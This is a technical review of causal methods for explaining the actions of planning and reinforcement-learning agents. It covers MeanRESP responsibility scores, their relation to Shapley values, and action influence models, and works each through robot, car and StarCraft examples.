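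Setting a value by hand is awkward, because values are supposed to follow from rewards and probabilities through the Bellman equation. Interventions always override an equation, so this one is allowed, but it leaves a planner whose estimate for the depot disagrees with the rewards it came from. Nashed and colleagues therefore treat V-type analysis as inherently approximate. Instead of applying the Halpern-Pearl test, they search ahead for the future states with the most influence. One of their measures, for values that are never negative or never positive, is

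$$I(s,s') = \frac{|V(s')\,T(s,\pi(s),s')|}{|V(s)|}$$

This is the share of the current value that comes from $s'$. For the depot it is $10 \times 0.7 / 7 = 1$. For the garage, again ignoring discounting, it is $3.5/6.5 = 0.54$ for the dry fork and 0.46 for the wet fork. But if driving to the fork is the robot's only option at the garage, neither state affected what it did. Nashed and colleagues list their method as causal for all four types of explanation, but that label seems too strong for this one.

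### Four answers and four imagined changes

| Type | Why the robot took the short path | What we imagine changing | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | The ground was dry | The weather | The whole policy |
| R | The parcel was worth more than 8.57 | The payment | Weather, probabilities, other rewards |
| T | The chance of success was above 0.6 | The odds on dry ground | Weather, rewards |
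| V | The likely next state was valuable | The value of reaching the depot | Weather, probabilities, other values |

The F-type answer puts the same robot in a different situation, while the R- and T-type answers put a robot with different rewards or odds in the same situation and let it plan again. The difference matters when the robot planned its policy last month and has only looked up actions since. Wet ground would change what it does today, but worn wheels that lower the real chance of success to 0.5 would not, unless someone updates the number and runs the planner again. For a neural network that maps states directly to actions, only the F-type question makes sense, because the network contains no rewards or probabilities in a form that anyone could change and interpret.

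Nashed and colleagues show how the four types of cause differ in a small grid with four goals, where a robot at a junction turns left. The F-type causes are its location and the fact that it is not at a repair station. The R-type causes are the rewards of two of the goals, and the T-type causes are the probabilities of where a left or a right turn will lead. The V-type cause is the goal worth 80, even though a left turn is more likely to lead to one worth −50. In one version, the robot gains 2 for each repair instead of losing 1. The goal worth 80 then stops being a cause, because the robot keeps returning for repairs and never goes there. An engineer who expected that goal to matter would learn that the rewards were badly designed. The researchers checked these explanations by eye in a tiny world, so the examples are better evidence that the four types answer different questions than that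 the answers will be good in a large world.

We can also use the planning model to study a partly fixed policy, although Nashed and colleagues did not do this in their experiments. Suppose the robot in the garage could either hand its parcel to a courier, which is worth 6.2, or drive to the fork, which is worth 6.5 without discounting. If we force it to take the short path whatever the weather, driving to the fork is worth only 6, and the courier is the better choice. So the robot drives to the fork because it can choose its path when it gets there.

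Nashed and colleagues keep the two models apart because a single graph would take more computation and, they argue, would not allow any additional types of inference. The second reason is doubtful, because a single graph could identify causes that the separate models exclude. Suppose the reward for the parcel is 15. The short path is then worth 10.5 on dry ground and 7.5 on wet ground, so the robot takes it in any weather, and the weather is not a cause in the state-factor model. A single graph could include the reward in the witness set. With the reward lowered to 10, the choice depends on the weather, so the dry ground is a cause with responsibility 1/2. Such a remote cause may not be worth reporting.

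### Layered graphs and loops

Nashed and colleagues need a *layered* causal graph to find causes exactly. Its variables fall into numbered layers, and every arrow runs from one layer to the next one down. The action is in layer 0 and the candidate causes are in the highest layer. A program can then work backwards, finding what in layer 1 caused the action, what in layer 2 caused that, and so on. The state-factor model always has three layers (factors, state, action), so its analysis is exact for any MDP with discrete states.

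The planning model has a problem with loops. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and a robot that fails on the short path slides back to the dry fork, where it can choose again. The fork's value then depends on itself, so the values can't be arranged in layers.

A *finite horizon*, meaning a limit on the number of steps, removes the loop. If the robot gets at most two choices, we can treat "at the fork with two choices left" and "at the fork with one choice left" as different states. The later one is worth 7, and the earlier one is worth $7 + 0.3 \times 0.9 \times 7 = 8.89$. To do this in general, Nashed and colleagues follow every path from the current state up to the horizon, label each state with the step at which the agent reaches it, and merge copies that have the same state and step. They prove that the resulting layered graph always preserves the cause-effect relationships in the planner's choice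 of action. The proof maps each labelled copy back to its original state and relies on earlier results that such maps preserve causal relationships.

The second chance changes the T-type answer. The short path is now worth trying first whenever $10p + (1-p) \times 0.9 \times 6 > 6$, so $p$ only has to be above about 0.13.

Making copies gives each attempt its own chance of success. If we lower only the chance on the first attempt, the robot still takes the short path, since even certain failure leaves it with a second choice worth $0.9 \times 7 = 6.3$. If we lower both chances to 0.1, it takes the long path. So the chance on the first attempt is a cause only with the second in the witness set, and its responsibility is 1/2. If both attempts share a single chance of success, that chance has responsibility 1. Nashed and colleagues suggest replacing variables that change together with the rule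 that generates them, such as one probability of slipping for a whole grid. They propose this mainly to reduce computation, but here it also gives a more natural answer.

Exactness has two other limits. The program can only test a finite list of values, so rewards and probabilities must be rounded. Testing $p$ in steps of 0.25 for the original robot shows that the choice changes at 0.5 but does not reveal that the threshold is 0.6. The candidate causes must also all be in the same layer, so a single cause cannot combine a reward one step away with a reward three steps away.

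When there is no limit on the number of steps, Nashed and colleagues remove the loops from the graph. They pick a horizon, drop the states beyond it, and label the rest with their distance from the current state. They then delete every arrow that does not run from a farther state to a nearer one. This always gives a layered graph, but it loses the influence of distant states and of moves that lead no farther from the current state.

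The loss can change the explanation. If the robot can retry forever, the dry fork is worth about 9.59, and the true threshold for $p$ is still 0.13. The arrow from the fork back to itself must be removed, however long the horizon is. If the modeller drops the value of returning to the fork, the threshold becomes 0.6. If the modeller instead freezes that value at 9.59, the short path looks better even when it never succeeds, because failure is still worth $0.9 \times 9.59 = 8.63$, so the chance of success isn't a cause. Unrolling the loop for a few steps would avoid both mistakes here, though the graph grows with every step.

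### Earlier methods, one component at a time

Researchers had already been explaining MDP decisions for years, mostly with heuristics that were each based on one component. The four below all identify something relevant to the calculation, but none tests whether changing it would have changed the action.

The method in *Policy Explanation in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues, 2008) selects the most relevant state factor. It was meant to help power-plant operators, who have to take in a lot of information quickly in an emergency. According to Nashed and colleagues, the version in *Generating Explanations Based on Markov Decision Processes* (Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues, 2009) gives each factor new values and measures how much the value of the state changes. This is close to an F-type test, but it measures changes in the state's value when it should check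 whether the chosen action changes. Suppose our robot sometimes carries express parcels, which pay double on both paths. Switching from standard to express on a dry day raises the value of the fork from 7 to 14, while switching from dry to wet only lowers it from 7 to 6. The method would therefore cite the type of parcel, which never affects the route, instead of the weather, which does.

In *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, Khan, Poupart and Black (2009) explain an action by proving that it is the best one. They write its value as a sum of terms, each a reward multiplied by the expected number of times the agent collects it, with later times discounted. They add terms to the explanation from largest to smallest, assuming the worst possible reward for everything left out, and stop as soon as the total exceeds the value of every other action. One term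 is enough for the robot, because it gets the full payment 0.7 times on average. That is worth 7, which exceeds the alternative's 6 even if the other 0.3 earns nothing.

These explanations can be short. In a system that advised students on courses, Khan and colleagues needed one term in 134 cases and two in 48, out of a possible four. In a system that helped people with dementia wash their hands, they needed between two and six terms out of a possible 19. Their method also cannot justify an action that is not optimal, which is a useful safeguard. But a term can be necessary for the proof without making any difference to the choice. Suppose the robot earns 20 for being home by night and nothing otherwise, and it will get home in time whichever path it takes. The totals are now 27 and 26, and the proof has to include the 20 to exceed 26. Yet no change to that bonus would alter the route, because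 it adds the same amount to both totals.

Reward decomposition keeps a separate total for each kind of reward. Nashed and colleagues describe 2019 work by Zoe Juozapaitis and others that uses it to study how extreme rewards affect an agent's choice. Suppose the long path's 6 is 10 for the parcel minus 4 for the extra time. The short path is then 3 worse on parcels and 4 better on time, which makes the trade-off clear. If the robot has only one choice to make, the totals also show how far the time penalty would have to fall before it switched paths. They can't show this over many steps, because they are calculated for the agent's current policy, and a different penalty could also change what the agent does later. A causal test therefore has to solve the problem again with the new penalty.

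Ning Wang and colleagues worked in 2016 on partially observable MDPs, in which the agent cannot see the state and has to act on a *belief*, a probability for each possible state. According to Nashed and colleagues, Wang's explanations tell people how likely the agent thinks various events are. A robot with an unreliable moisture sensor might say that it is 80% sure the ground is dry. With belief $b$ that the ground is dry, the short path is worth $5 + 2b$, which is more than 6 when $b$ is above 0.5. So the causal answer would be that the robot was more than 50% sure. The 80% figure is true, but someone who hears only that figure can't tell whether 70% would have been enough.

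### Chance outcomes and hidden states

Nashed and colleagues say that their method explains an agent's choices but not their outcomes. The planning model contains the number 0.7, but it has no variable for the loose gravel that made this trip fail.

They also assume that the agent knows which state it is in. They say that a sampling version of their algorithm could "in theory" handle partially observable MDPs, but they do not test this. For those problems, the state-factor model would have to be rebuilt with arrows from the sensor reading to the belief and from the belief to the action, because the state would no longer determine the action. If the faulty sensor reads "dry" on wet ground, the robot may take the short path, and the explanation "because the ground was dry" would be false. Causal models have been used with hidden states elsewhere. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution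 in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) connects structural causal models to problems where several agents each see only part of the situation. But it examines which agents' actions caused an outcome, not what in an agent's calculation caused its action.

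## Finding and ranking the causes of an action

The robot's calculation at the fork has so few numbers that we could find the causes of its choice by hand. For a planner with many state factors or thousands of rewards, we need a program to search for causes. It usually finds more than people want to hear, so it should also rank them. Nashed and colleagues do both with an algorithm called MeanRESP, which computes a mean responsibility score. They adapted it from RESP, a score that Leopoldo Bertossi and others introduced in 2020 to explain the outputs of classifiers.

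### The search, step by step

MeanRESP takes a list of variables that might be causes, a policy and the current state. It then works as follows:

1. Pick a candidate set $X$, such as the pedestrian in front of the automated car.
2. Pick a witness set $W$ from the other variables. Start with the empty set, then try every set of one variable, then every set of two, and so on.
3. Give the witness variables some values. Check that the action stays the same when all of them, or any subset of them, take these values while $X$ keeps its own. If the action changes, this setting contributes nothing.
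4. If the action survives, change $X$ to each of its other values in turn. Count how many of these changes flip the action, and divide by the number of values that $X$ can take.
5. After trying every setting of every witness set of this size, add up the results and divide by the number of settings and by one more than the witness size.

With $\beta$ for the witness size, $t$ for the number of settings tried and $\sigma$ for the sum of the results from step 4, the score is

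$$\rho = \frac{\sigma}{t\,(1+\beta)}$$

If $\rho$ is above zero, $X$ is a weak cause, and the program records the score and moves on to the next candidate. Otherwise it tries larger witness sets. Step 3 is the stricter 2005 form of Halpern and Pearl's condition AC2(b), and step 4 is AC2(a).

Take the car that brakes for a pedestrian *or* a red light, with both present. With an empty witness set, removing the pedestrian changes nothing, because the car still brakes for the light. The program therefore moves to witness sets of one variable, and the only one is the light, which can be red or green. If it stays red, removing the pedestrian again changes nothing. If it turns green, the car still brakes for the pedestrian, so the setting passes step 3, and removing the pedestrian flips the action. One of the pedestrian variable's two values produces a flip, so this setting contributes 1/2. The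 score is

$$\rho = \frac{0 + 1/2}{2 \times 2} = \frac{1}{8}$$

If the car brakes only when both a pedestrian and a red light are present, removing the pedestrian is enough to change the action, so the witness set is empty. There is only one setting, and the score is 1/2.

Chockler and Halpern's formula gives 1/2 and 1 for the same two cases. It depends only on the size of the smallest change that makes the action depend on the pedestrian, regardless of how many other changes of that size would fail to do so. MeanRESP halves the first score by averaging over the failures too, including the setting where the light stays red. It also halves both scores by counting the pedestrian's actual value in the denominator, although that value can never produce a flip.

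The program also tests the pedestrian and the light as a pair. The pair scores 1/4 under the "or" rule, since only one of its four combinations stops the braking, and 3/4 under the "and" rule. In both cases it outranks either variable alone. Larger sets have more ways to change an action, so a ranking of all weak causes would favour needlessly large explanations. A separate routine from Nashed and colleagues sorts the weak causes by size and deletes any that contains a smaller one, which leaves only the actual causes. In this example, it removes the pair.

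### Choices inside the score

Nashed and colleagues describe three choices that can change the scores, and see no reason from first principles to prefer one option over another.

The definition of cause can be the original from 2001 or the update from 2005, but not Halpern's modified version. In the earlier example of a car that stops for a red light while someone stands at the kerb without stepping out, the red light scores 1/2 under both definitions. The person at the kerb scores 0 under the 2005 definition. Under the 2001 definition, the person scores 1/24, because the braking depends on the person in one of the four settings of the other two variables. Ranking therefore places this spurious cause far below the red light, even under the definition that admits it.

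Another choice is whether to divide the score by the number of values that $X$ can take. A variable with many values has more chances to flip the action, so without the division a ten-valued variable could score 9. But the division creates its own bias, since a two-valued variable can never score above 1/2 while a ten-valued one can reach 9/10. Dividing by the number of *other* values would avoid both problems, and would give the pedestrian scores of 1/4 and 1.

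The program can also continue past the smallest witness size that works. Stopping there saves time, but the score then doesn't reflect whether a variable matters in many imagined situations or just a few. Nashed and colleagues describe their main algorithm as counting all sizes, although the printed steps stop at the first success. Their general version adds the scores from every size, which raises the pedestrian's score under the "and" rule from 1/2 to 5/8. They expect causes with small witness sets to score *lower* when all sizes count. Adding more scores can't lower a total, but averaging over sizes would lower the pedestrian's score to 5/16.

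### The robot that repairs itself for ever

To check whether the causes make sense, Nashed and colleagues applied MeanRESP to the small grid with four goals. The robot starts at the bottom and can go up, left or right, or repair itself. Its state factors are its location, the time until it breaks down (0 to 5), and whether its square is normal, a repair station or dangerous. The penalty is 10 for breaking down or entering a dangerous square and 1 for an ordinary step.

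At the junction, going left leads towards goal 2 (worth −50) with probability 0.6 and towards goal 1 (worth 80) with probability 0.4. Going right almost always leads to goal 3 (worth −40), with a 1% chance of goal 4 (worth 100). If we ignore the cost of steps and repairs, left is worth 2 on average and right is worth −38.6.

| Where the robot is | Type | A repair | Action | Causes and scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
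| Repair station, 5 steps from failure | F | earns 2 | repair | station 0.64 |
| Below the junction | F | earns 2 | up | normal square 0.50, location 0.26 |
| Junction | F | earns 2 | left | location 0.60, normal square 0.50 |
| Left of the junction, 2 steps from failure, goal 2 worth 90 | F | costs 1 | left | time to failure 0.85, location 0.68, normal square 0.60 |
| Junction | R | costs 1 | left | goal 3's reward 0.55, goal 1's reward 0.30 |
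| Junction | R | earns 2 | left | goal 3's reward 0.55 |
| Junction, goals worth 80, 80, 70 and 100 | T | costs 1 | left | odds of a right turn 0.66 |
| Junction | T | costs 1 | left | odds of a right turn 0.66, odds of a left turn 0.56 |

The causes mostly match what one can work out by hand. In the fifth row, rewards may range from −100 to 100. Raising goal 3's reward enough, or lowering goal 1's enough, makes right a better choice than left, so both are causes. Goal 2's reward is not a cause because even setting it to −100 leaves left at −28, still well above −38.6. In the fourth row, the robot is heading for a repair because it would break down on the direct route to goal 2. Its time to failure is therefore the top cause, though it did not matter in the earlier rows.

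In the sixth row, each repair has a reward of 2, so the robot keeps going back for repairs and goal 1 is no longer among the causes. An engineer can tell from this that the rewards are badly designed, but only by noticing that goal 1 is missing. The repair reward is not listed as a cause, because the robot turns left whether that reward is 2 or −1.

The first row shows the fault more directly. The robot is repairing itself when its time to failure is already at the maximum, and time to failure is not a cause of the repair. A robot that repaired itself because it was worn would have stopped repairing by then. Asking about the strange action therefore seems a better way to find the fault than asking about a sensible-looking turn the robot made beforehand.

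The scores are harder to trust than the lists of causes. Some fit the formula. In the seventh row, right becomes the better choice once its chance of reaching goal 4 exceeds 1/3, so two thirds of the possible values change the action, close to the reported 0.66. However, time to failure has six values, so its score cannot exceed 5/6, or about 0.83, under the stopping rule, but the reported score is 0.85. Nashed and colleagues may have used a different variant for some of the scores.

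"Normal square" counts as a cause below the junction because the robot would repair itself if there were a station there, even though the map has no station on that square. MeanRESP changes each factor separately, without checking whether the resulting state can occur. The imagined state is easy to understand here, but changing speed, distance and time to collision separately would sometimes test the policy in physically impossible situations.

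### Too many imagined situations

The obvious drawback of this search is its cost. Suppose there are $n$ factors with $d$ values each. For a single candidate, the program can leave each of the other factors alone or give it any of its $d$ values, so there are

$$(d+1)^{\,n-1}$$

witness settings to try. With eight factors of two values each, this is 2,187. With twenty values each, it is about 1.8 billion, and that is for one factor. Step 3 adds a check for every subset of each witness set, and candidate sets of two or more variables multiply the total again.

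A single test of a state factor takes little computation, because the program only looks up an action in the policy. For each test of rewards or transition probabilities, it has to solve at least part of the planning problem again.

The exact search that works backwards through a layered causal graph has an even worse bound, which grows exponentially with the number of states times the number of actions. Nashed and colleagues concede that such worst-case bounds look hopeless, but they expect much less computation in practice because most actions lead to only a few states, the search can stop early, and the program can first delete every variable that has no path to the action being explained.

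A simple way to reduce computation is to limit the witness size. If the limit is $\beta$, the program can miss only low-scoring causes, those with scores of at most $1/(\beta+2)$. For example, with a limit of 1, any cause it misses has a score of at most 1/3.

### Sampling

Monte Carlo MeanRESP tests a random selection of candidates, witness sets and values instead of all of them. It can also handle factors with continuous values, such as speed, without first rounding them to a grid. The amount of computation now depends mainly on how many samples the user asks for. The only exponential step left is checking every subset of a witness set, which the 2001 definition doesn't require, and a limit on the witness size keeps that step small.

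Sampling never falsely identifies a weak cause, because the score starts at zero and only a setting that passes the full test can raise it. But sampling can miss a weak cause if the program doesn't draw a setting that passes, so a score of zero doesn't rule one out.

This guarantee does not extend to actual causes. Suppose the car's radio is also on the list, and sampling finds that "pedestrian and radio" is a weak cause but misses that the pedestrian alone is one too. The routine that deletes oversized causes then has no smaller cause to compare with the pair, so the radio stays in the explanation.

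If $\rho^*$ is the true score of a cause, Nashed and colleagues show that the probability of missing it in $n$ independent samples is at most

$$(1-\rho^*)^n$$

so the causes most likely to go missing are those with low scores. For the pedestrian under the "or" rule, suppose that each sample picks witness size 0 or 1 with equal probability and draws the pedestrian's new value from both possible values. A sample then succeeds if it picks size 1, turns the light green and removes the pedestrian, which happens one time in eight. After 50 samples, the program has a 0.13% chance of having missed the pedestrian. The score averaged over both sizes is 1/16, so the bound is about 4%, which is safe but loose.

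The paper also gives a lower bound on the miss rate, $(1-k\rho^*)^n$, where $k$ is the number of variables outside the candidate set. This bound is wrong for the pedestrian, where $k=1$, because it gives 4%, far above the true 0.13%. The proof divides by the witness size, but the algorithm divides by the witness size plus one. Replacing $k$ with $k+1$ corrects the bound.

Getting the score right takes more samples than finding the cause. For the estimate $\hat\rho$, Nashed and colleagues prove that

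$$P\big(|\hat\rho-\rho^*| \ge \sqrt{\epsilon\rho^*}\big) \le 2e^{-\epsilon n/3k}$$

With eight factors, this formula requires about 7,750 samples to estimate a score of 0.25 to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. That is probably more than necessary. If a new witness size is drawn for each sample, each sample contributes a number between 0 and 1. The standard Chernoff bound for averages of such numbers does not include $k$, and it gives the same guarantee with about 1,100 samples.

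In an example with a classifier, sampling identified the top causes before the others. Nashed and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on 435 voting records from the US Congress, each covering 16 issues. For one record, they compared the program's estimate of the five votes most responsible for the classification with the exact answer. After 10 samples, the program had the top two right, the votes on the budget resolution and on duty-free exports, but only one of the other three. After 50 samples it had four of the five, and after 95 it had all five in the right order.

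The run-time experiments used Lunar Lander, a simulated landing craft with eight state factors and four actions. They varied the number of factors from 2 to 8 and the number of values per factor from 2 to 20, with results averaged over 60 trials on a laptop. The exact version's run time grew so fast that the results are plotted on logarithmic axes, one of which extends to ten million seconds, or about 116 days. The sampled version stayed efficient as the problem grew. The experiments covered only single-factor causes, the most favourable case for the exact version, and did not cover rewards or transition probabilities, where each test takes much more computation.

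To time the sampled version, the researchers ran 10,000 samples, compared each estimate with the exact scores, and recorded when the total error fell below 0.01 and stayed there. This prevents a lucky early estimate from counting as success, but someone who needs sampling has no exact scores to compare with, so they cannot tell when to stop.

Nashed and colleagues hope that automatic measures of similarity between lists of causes could eventually be used to decide when to stop sampling. In 60 Lunar Lander states, they tracked several such measures over 5,000 samples. The scores soon came close to their true values, but the order of the causes was still changing because some scores were nearly tied. An explanation that names the top four causes can therefore change even when every score is almost right. No single measure captured all the changes, and the researchers do not know which changes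 people would notice.

### Responsibility and Shapley values

Many tools for explaining machine-learning models use Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised to divide the proceeds of a group effort among its members. In a model, the input factors take the place of the members, and a factor's share is the average difference its actual value makes to the output, over all the ways of fixing or varying the other factors. MeanRESP also averages over changes to other factors, which raises the question of whether it is a Shapley value too.

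Nashed and colleagues show that the two are closely related. Suppose a sample draws a witness size $\beta$ (each size equally likely), a witness set of that size, values for it, and a new value for $X$. Let $\phi_p$ be 1 if the action stays the same after changing only the witness variables, and 0 otherwise. Let $\phi_m$ be the same after changing $X$ as well. The sample contributes to the responsibility score only if the action survives the first change and not the second, so the expected score is

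$$E\left[\frac{\phi_p}{1+\beta}\,(\phi_p-\phi_m)\right]$$

Without the fraction, the formula reduces to $E[\phi_p-\phi_m]$, which is the Shapley value of a single factor. The fraction gives less weight to situations that differ from the real one in many ways, and it excludes those where changing the witness variables has already changed the action. Nashed and colleagues describe the result as a distance-weighted Shapley value. Unlike a Shapley value, it also applies to sets of factors.

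They then claim that a factor's Shapley value is always at least as large as its responsibility. Their proof is that the fraction lies between 0 and 1, so multiplying by it can only reduce the result. That holds for positive terms, but $\phi_p-\phi_m$ can also be −1, and multiplying a negative term by the fraction makes the total larger.

A simple rule shows the problem. A robot has two moisture sensors and moves only if they agree. Both read "dry", so it moves. To score the first sensor, suppose we always switch it to "wet":

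- If we leave the second sensor alone, the robot stops. This contributes 1 to both measures.
- If we set the second sensor to "dry", which it already reads, the robot also stops. This contributes 1 to the Shapley value and 1/2 to responsibility, because the witness set has one member.
- If we set the second sensor to "wet", the robot has already stopped, and switching the first sensor makes it move again. This contributes −1 to the Shapley value and 0 to responsibility.

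The last two cases average 0 for the Shapley value and 1/4 for responsibility. Averaging again over the two witness sizes gives a Shapley value of 0.5 and a responsibility of 0.625, so the claimed bound fails. (The equations draw the new value from all possible values, including the actual one. This halves both numbers, to 0.25 and 0.3125, and responsibility is still larger.)

The table compares the measures for this rule and the two braking rules, with the new value drawn from all possible values.

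| Action depends on | Chockler and Halpern | MeanRESP, smallest witness size | MeanRESP, averaged over sizes | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either factor | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/8 |
| Both factors | 1 | 1/2 | 5/16 | 3/8 |
| The factors being equal | 1 | 1/2 | 5/16 | 1/4 |

The bound holds for the averaged version when there are no negative terms, as with the braking rules, but not for the version that stops at the smallest witness size. When the car needs both reasons to brake, that version gives 1/2, while the Shapley value is 3/8. MeanRESP gives a factor the same score in the second and third rows, since changing it alone would change the action in both. The Shapley value is lower in the third row because the reading that now keeps the robot moving would stop it if the other sensor changed.

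### How much the choice of measure matters

To find out how often these differences matter, Nashed and colleagues compared MeanRESP with the 2001 definition, MeanRESP with the 2005 definition, and an established way of estimating Shapley values. They used 60 states from each of four simulated environments: Lunar Lander, a highway driving task, a taxi that collects and delivers passengers on a grid, and the card game blackjack. For Lunar Lander and the highway task, the policies were neural networks trained by trial and error, so only state factors could serve as causes.

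The table gives the average correlation between the scores from each pair of methods, where 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly.

| Environment | 2001 and 2005 definitions | 2001 definition and Shapley | 2005 definition and Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Lunar Lander | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Taxi | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Blackjack | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

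In Lunar Lander and the taxi task, the 2001 definition agrees more closely with Shapley values than with the updated 2005 definition. This surprised Nashed and colleagues, but the equations suggest a reason. The expected score above, like the 2001 definition, checks only whether the action still occurs after the whole witness change. The 2005 definition also checks every smaller change, which removes further terms that a Shapley value would keep.

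People who receive an explanation will usually see only the top few factors, so the researchers also compared those. They took the top seven for the highway, four for Lunar Lander, two for the taxi and one for blackjack. They found that the sets differed by about 10–20% on average. In blackjack, the top factor under the 2001 definition differed from the top factor under the Shapley method in roughly one state in six. On the highway, one or two of the seven factors differed between these two methods.

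Some of this disagreement may be noise. Nashed and colleagues used 1,000 samples for this comparison, although they found that MeanRESP's results took about 2,000 to stabilize. The experiment measures only agreement, so it can't show which method is right. Still, two people using MeanRESP with different but reasonable definitions of cause could give a passenger different reasons for the same lane change.

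### Searching ahead for influential states

For V-type explanations, which cite future states, Nashed and colleagues replace the causal test with *beam search*. The number of possible futures grows quickly with each step, so the search keeps only the most promising states at each step.

The program starts from the current state and lists the states that may come next. It ranks them by influence, which is each one's share of the current state's value, and keeps the top $m$. It repeats this from each state it keeps, up to a chosen horizon. In the garage, a search with $m=1$ would keep the dry fork and drop the wet one, although their shares are nearly equal. To form an explanation, the program looks for state factors that the remaining states have in common.

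At the junction in the grid, goal 1 is the most influential future state, but only narrowly. If we again ignore the cost of steps, goal 1 contributes $0.4 \times 80 = 32$ and goal 2 contributes $0.6 \times (-50) = -30$, for a total of 2. Dividing each contribution by that total gives 16 and −15, which can't be read as shares. Nashed and colleagues acknowledge that influence is harder to interpret when values can be both positive and negative.

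The printed algorithm also measures each state's influence on the state just before it rather than on the current state. If one branch has a 90% chance and another 10%, and each then leads to only one further state, those two states tie in the ranking when they have equal value. Multiplying the shares along each path would preserve the difference between the branches.

A list of states at the horizon can leave out important earlier ones. Nashed and colleagues consider an action that avoids a bad state nearby and also leads to a good one later, and they suggest saving the top states from every step so that the nearby one is not lost. However, their formula multiplies a state's value by the probability of reaching it under the policy, so a danger that the agent is certain to avoid has probability zero and no influence. The search can identify reaching an open road as a reason for a car's lane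 change, but it cannot identify avoiding a collision as a reason if the lane change removed any chance of hitting the truck ahead. Finding that reason requires also following the foil, in which the car stays in its lane, to see where it would have led.

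## Explaining an action by what it brings about

A passenger whose car has just changed lanes may want to know where the new lane leads and where the old one would have led. The state-factor and planning models describe how the agent chose its action. Other methods instead model the world around the agent, and explain an action by tracing its effects through to the reward.

Explaining an action by what it brings about suits agents that have no calculation to inspect. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns a policy by trial and error, and a *model-free* agent does so without learning the transition probabilities or the reward function. F-type explanations still work for such an agent, but they do not show what the action is meant to achieve.

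### Arrows labelled with actions

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) introduced the *action influence model*, a structural causal model of the environment in which every arrow is labelled with an action. Each variable has a separate equation for every action that affects it, written $F_{X.A}$ for variable $X$ and action $A$. In the fork example, the reward would have one equation for the short path and another for the long path.

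An action influence model describes what each action does but leaves out the policy, which is how the agent picks an action. It would therefore have no equation for the path itself.

Madumal and colleagues' main example is a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies and attack each other. The agent has four actions and nine state variables, including its numbers of workers ($W$), supply depots ($S$), barracks ($B$) and units ($A_n$), and the enemy units and buildings it has destroyed ($D_u$ and $D_b$). Two of the equations are

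$$S \leftarrow F_{S.\text{build depot}}(W), \qquad A_n \leftarrow F_{A_n.\text{train marine}}(S, B)$$

Someone who knows the game has to draw the arrows. The program then fits the equations while the agent learns to play. It stores each step of play (state, action, reward and next state), samples random batches of these steps, and updates only the equations for the action taken. Linear equations were adequate in most of the test problems.

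### "Why A?" and "why not B?"

Suppose the agent builds a supply depot and a spectator asks why. The program starts from the variable that the action changes and follows the arrows until it reaches variables with no arrows leading out of them, which count as rewards:

$$S \rightarrow A_n \rightarrow D_u, D_b$$

The agent built a depot to have more depots, which allow it to have more units, which can destroy more of the enemy's units and buildings. This complete explanation could overwhelm the listener if the graph is large, so the minimal explanation keeps only the first variable, the rewards, and the variables immediately before the rewards. The first variable gives the immediate reason and the others give the goal.

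Nothing is cut from this chain, because the number of units comes directly between the depots and the rewards. If the chain ran from depots to barracks to units, the barracks would be left out. Links are cut based on their position, regardless of what the listener knows, and a newcomer to the game might need the barracks to see how depots relate to an army.

Now suppose the spectator asks why the agent did not build barracks. The program traces a second chain for the foil, $B \rightarrow A_n \rightarrow D_u, D_b$, and compares two sets of values:

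| | $W$ | $S$ | $B$ | $A_n$ | $D_u$ | $D_b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual situation | 12 | 1 | 2 | 22 | 10 | 7 |
| Situation in which barracks would be the choice | 12 | 3 | 2 | 22 | 10 | 7 |

Only the number of supply depots differs, with one in one case and three in the other. A sentence template turns this contrast into the answer that building a depot to have more of them is more desirable because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

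The answer leaves out both numbers, which are the informative part. The goal it gives fits the foil equally well, since barracks also lead to destroyed units, just as "it had a parcel to deliver" fits both of the robot's paths. The 3 is also hard to account for. Madumal and colleagues define the imagined situation by keeping the variables before the foil at their current values and using the equations to work out those after it. Depots do not come after barracks in the foil's chain, so by this definition $S$ should stay at 1. Madumal and colleagues describe 3 as the best value for choosing barracks, but give no rule for finding it. The program also does not use the agent's policy, which determines whether the agent would build barracks if it had three depots.

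### Actions that open the way to other actions

Building a depot brings no reward unless the agent later trains marines and attacks with them. People seem to care about these later steps. In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Madumal and colleagues collected 240 explanations of StarCraft agents' behavior, written by 30 people. Future actions were the third most common element, after the agent's actions and features of the situation. One participant wrote that the AI would want barracks so it could then train soldiers.

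Psychologists call this pattern, in which A enables B and B causes C, an *opportunity chain*. For example, water from a storm enables ice to form, and someone slips on the ice the next day. In psychology, a "distal" cause is usually one far in the past, but Madumal and colleagues use "distal action" for a later action that the current one makes possible. A distal explanation gives the goal, the later action, and the feature of the situation that prompted the current action.

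To find the feature, the program trains a decision tree to copy the agent's policy from recorded play. The tree has only as many endpoints as the agent has actions, which keeps the reasons short. In one example, the agent builds a depot, and the tree's reasons are that the agent has 4 units and 1 barracks. The program then deletes any variable that is not on the action's chain of effects. This removes the barracks, leaving the explanation that the agent has 4 units and its goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

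Madumal and colleagues describe this as removing causally irrelevant variables, but it can remove a cause of the choice. If the agent would have acted differently with more barracks, the number of barracks affected its choice, even if building a depot does not change that number. The loss is serious for someone who wants to influence the agent. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) points out that ordinary users cannot change a policy but can change their own behaviour. To influence the agent that way, they need to know what it responds to.

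For "why not?" questions, the program moves a value just past one of the tree's boundaries and checks whether the action changes. An agent with 3 barracks builds a depot, but with 1.99 it would build barracks, so the answer contrasts 3 with 1.99. This applies the but-for test of an F-type explanation to a copy of the policy. The copy also predicted the agent's next action more accurately than the best action influence model, with 97% against 95% in StarCraft and 89% against 70% in a task where a car has to climb a hill.

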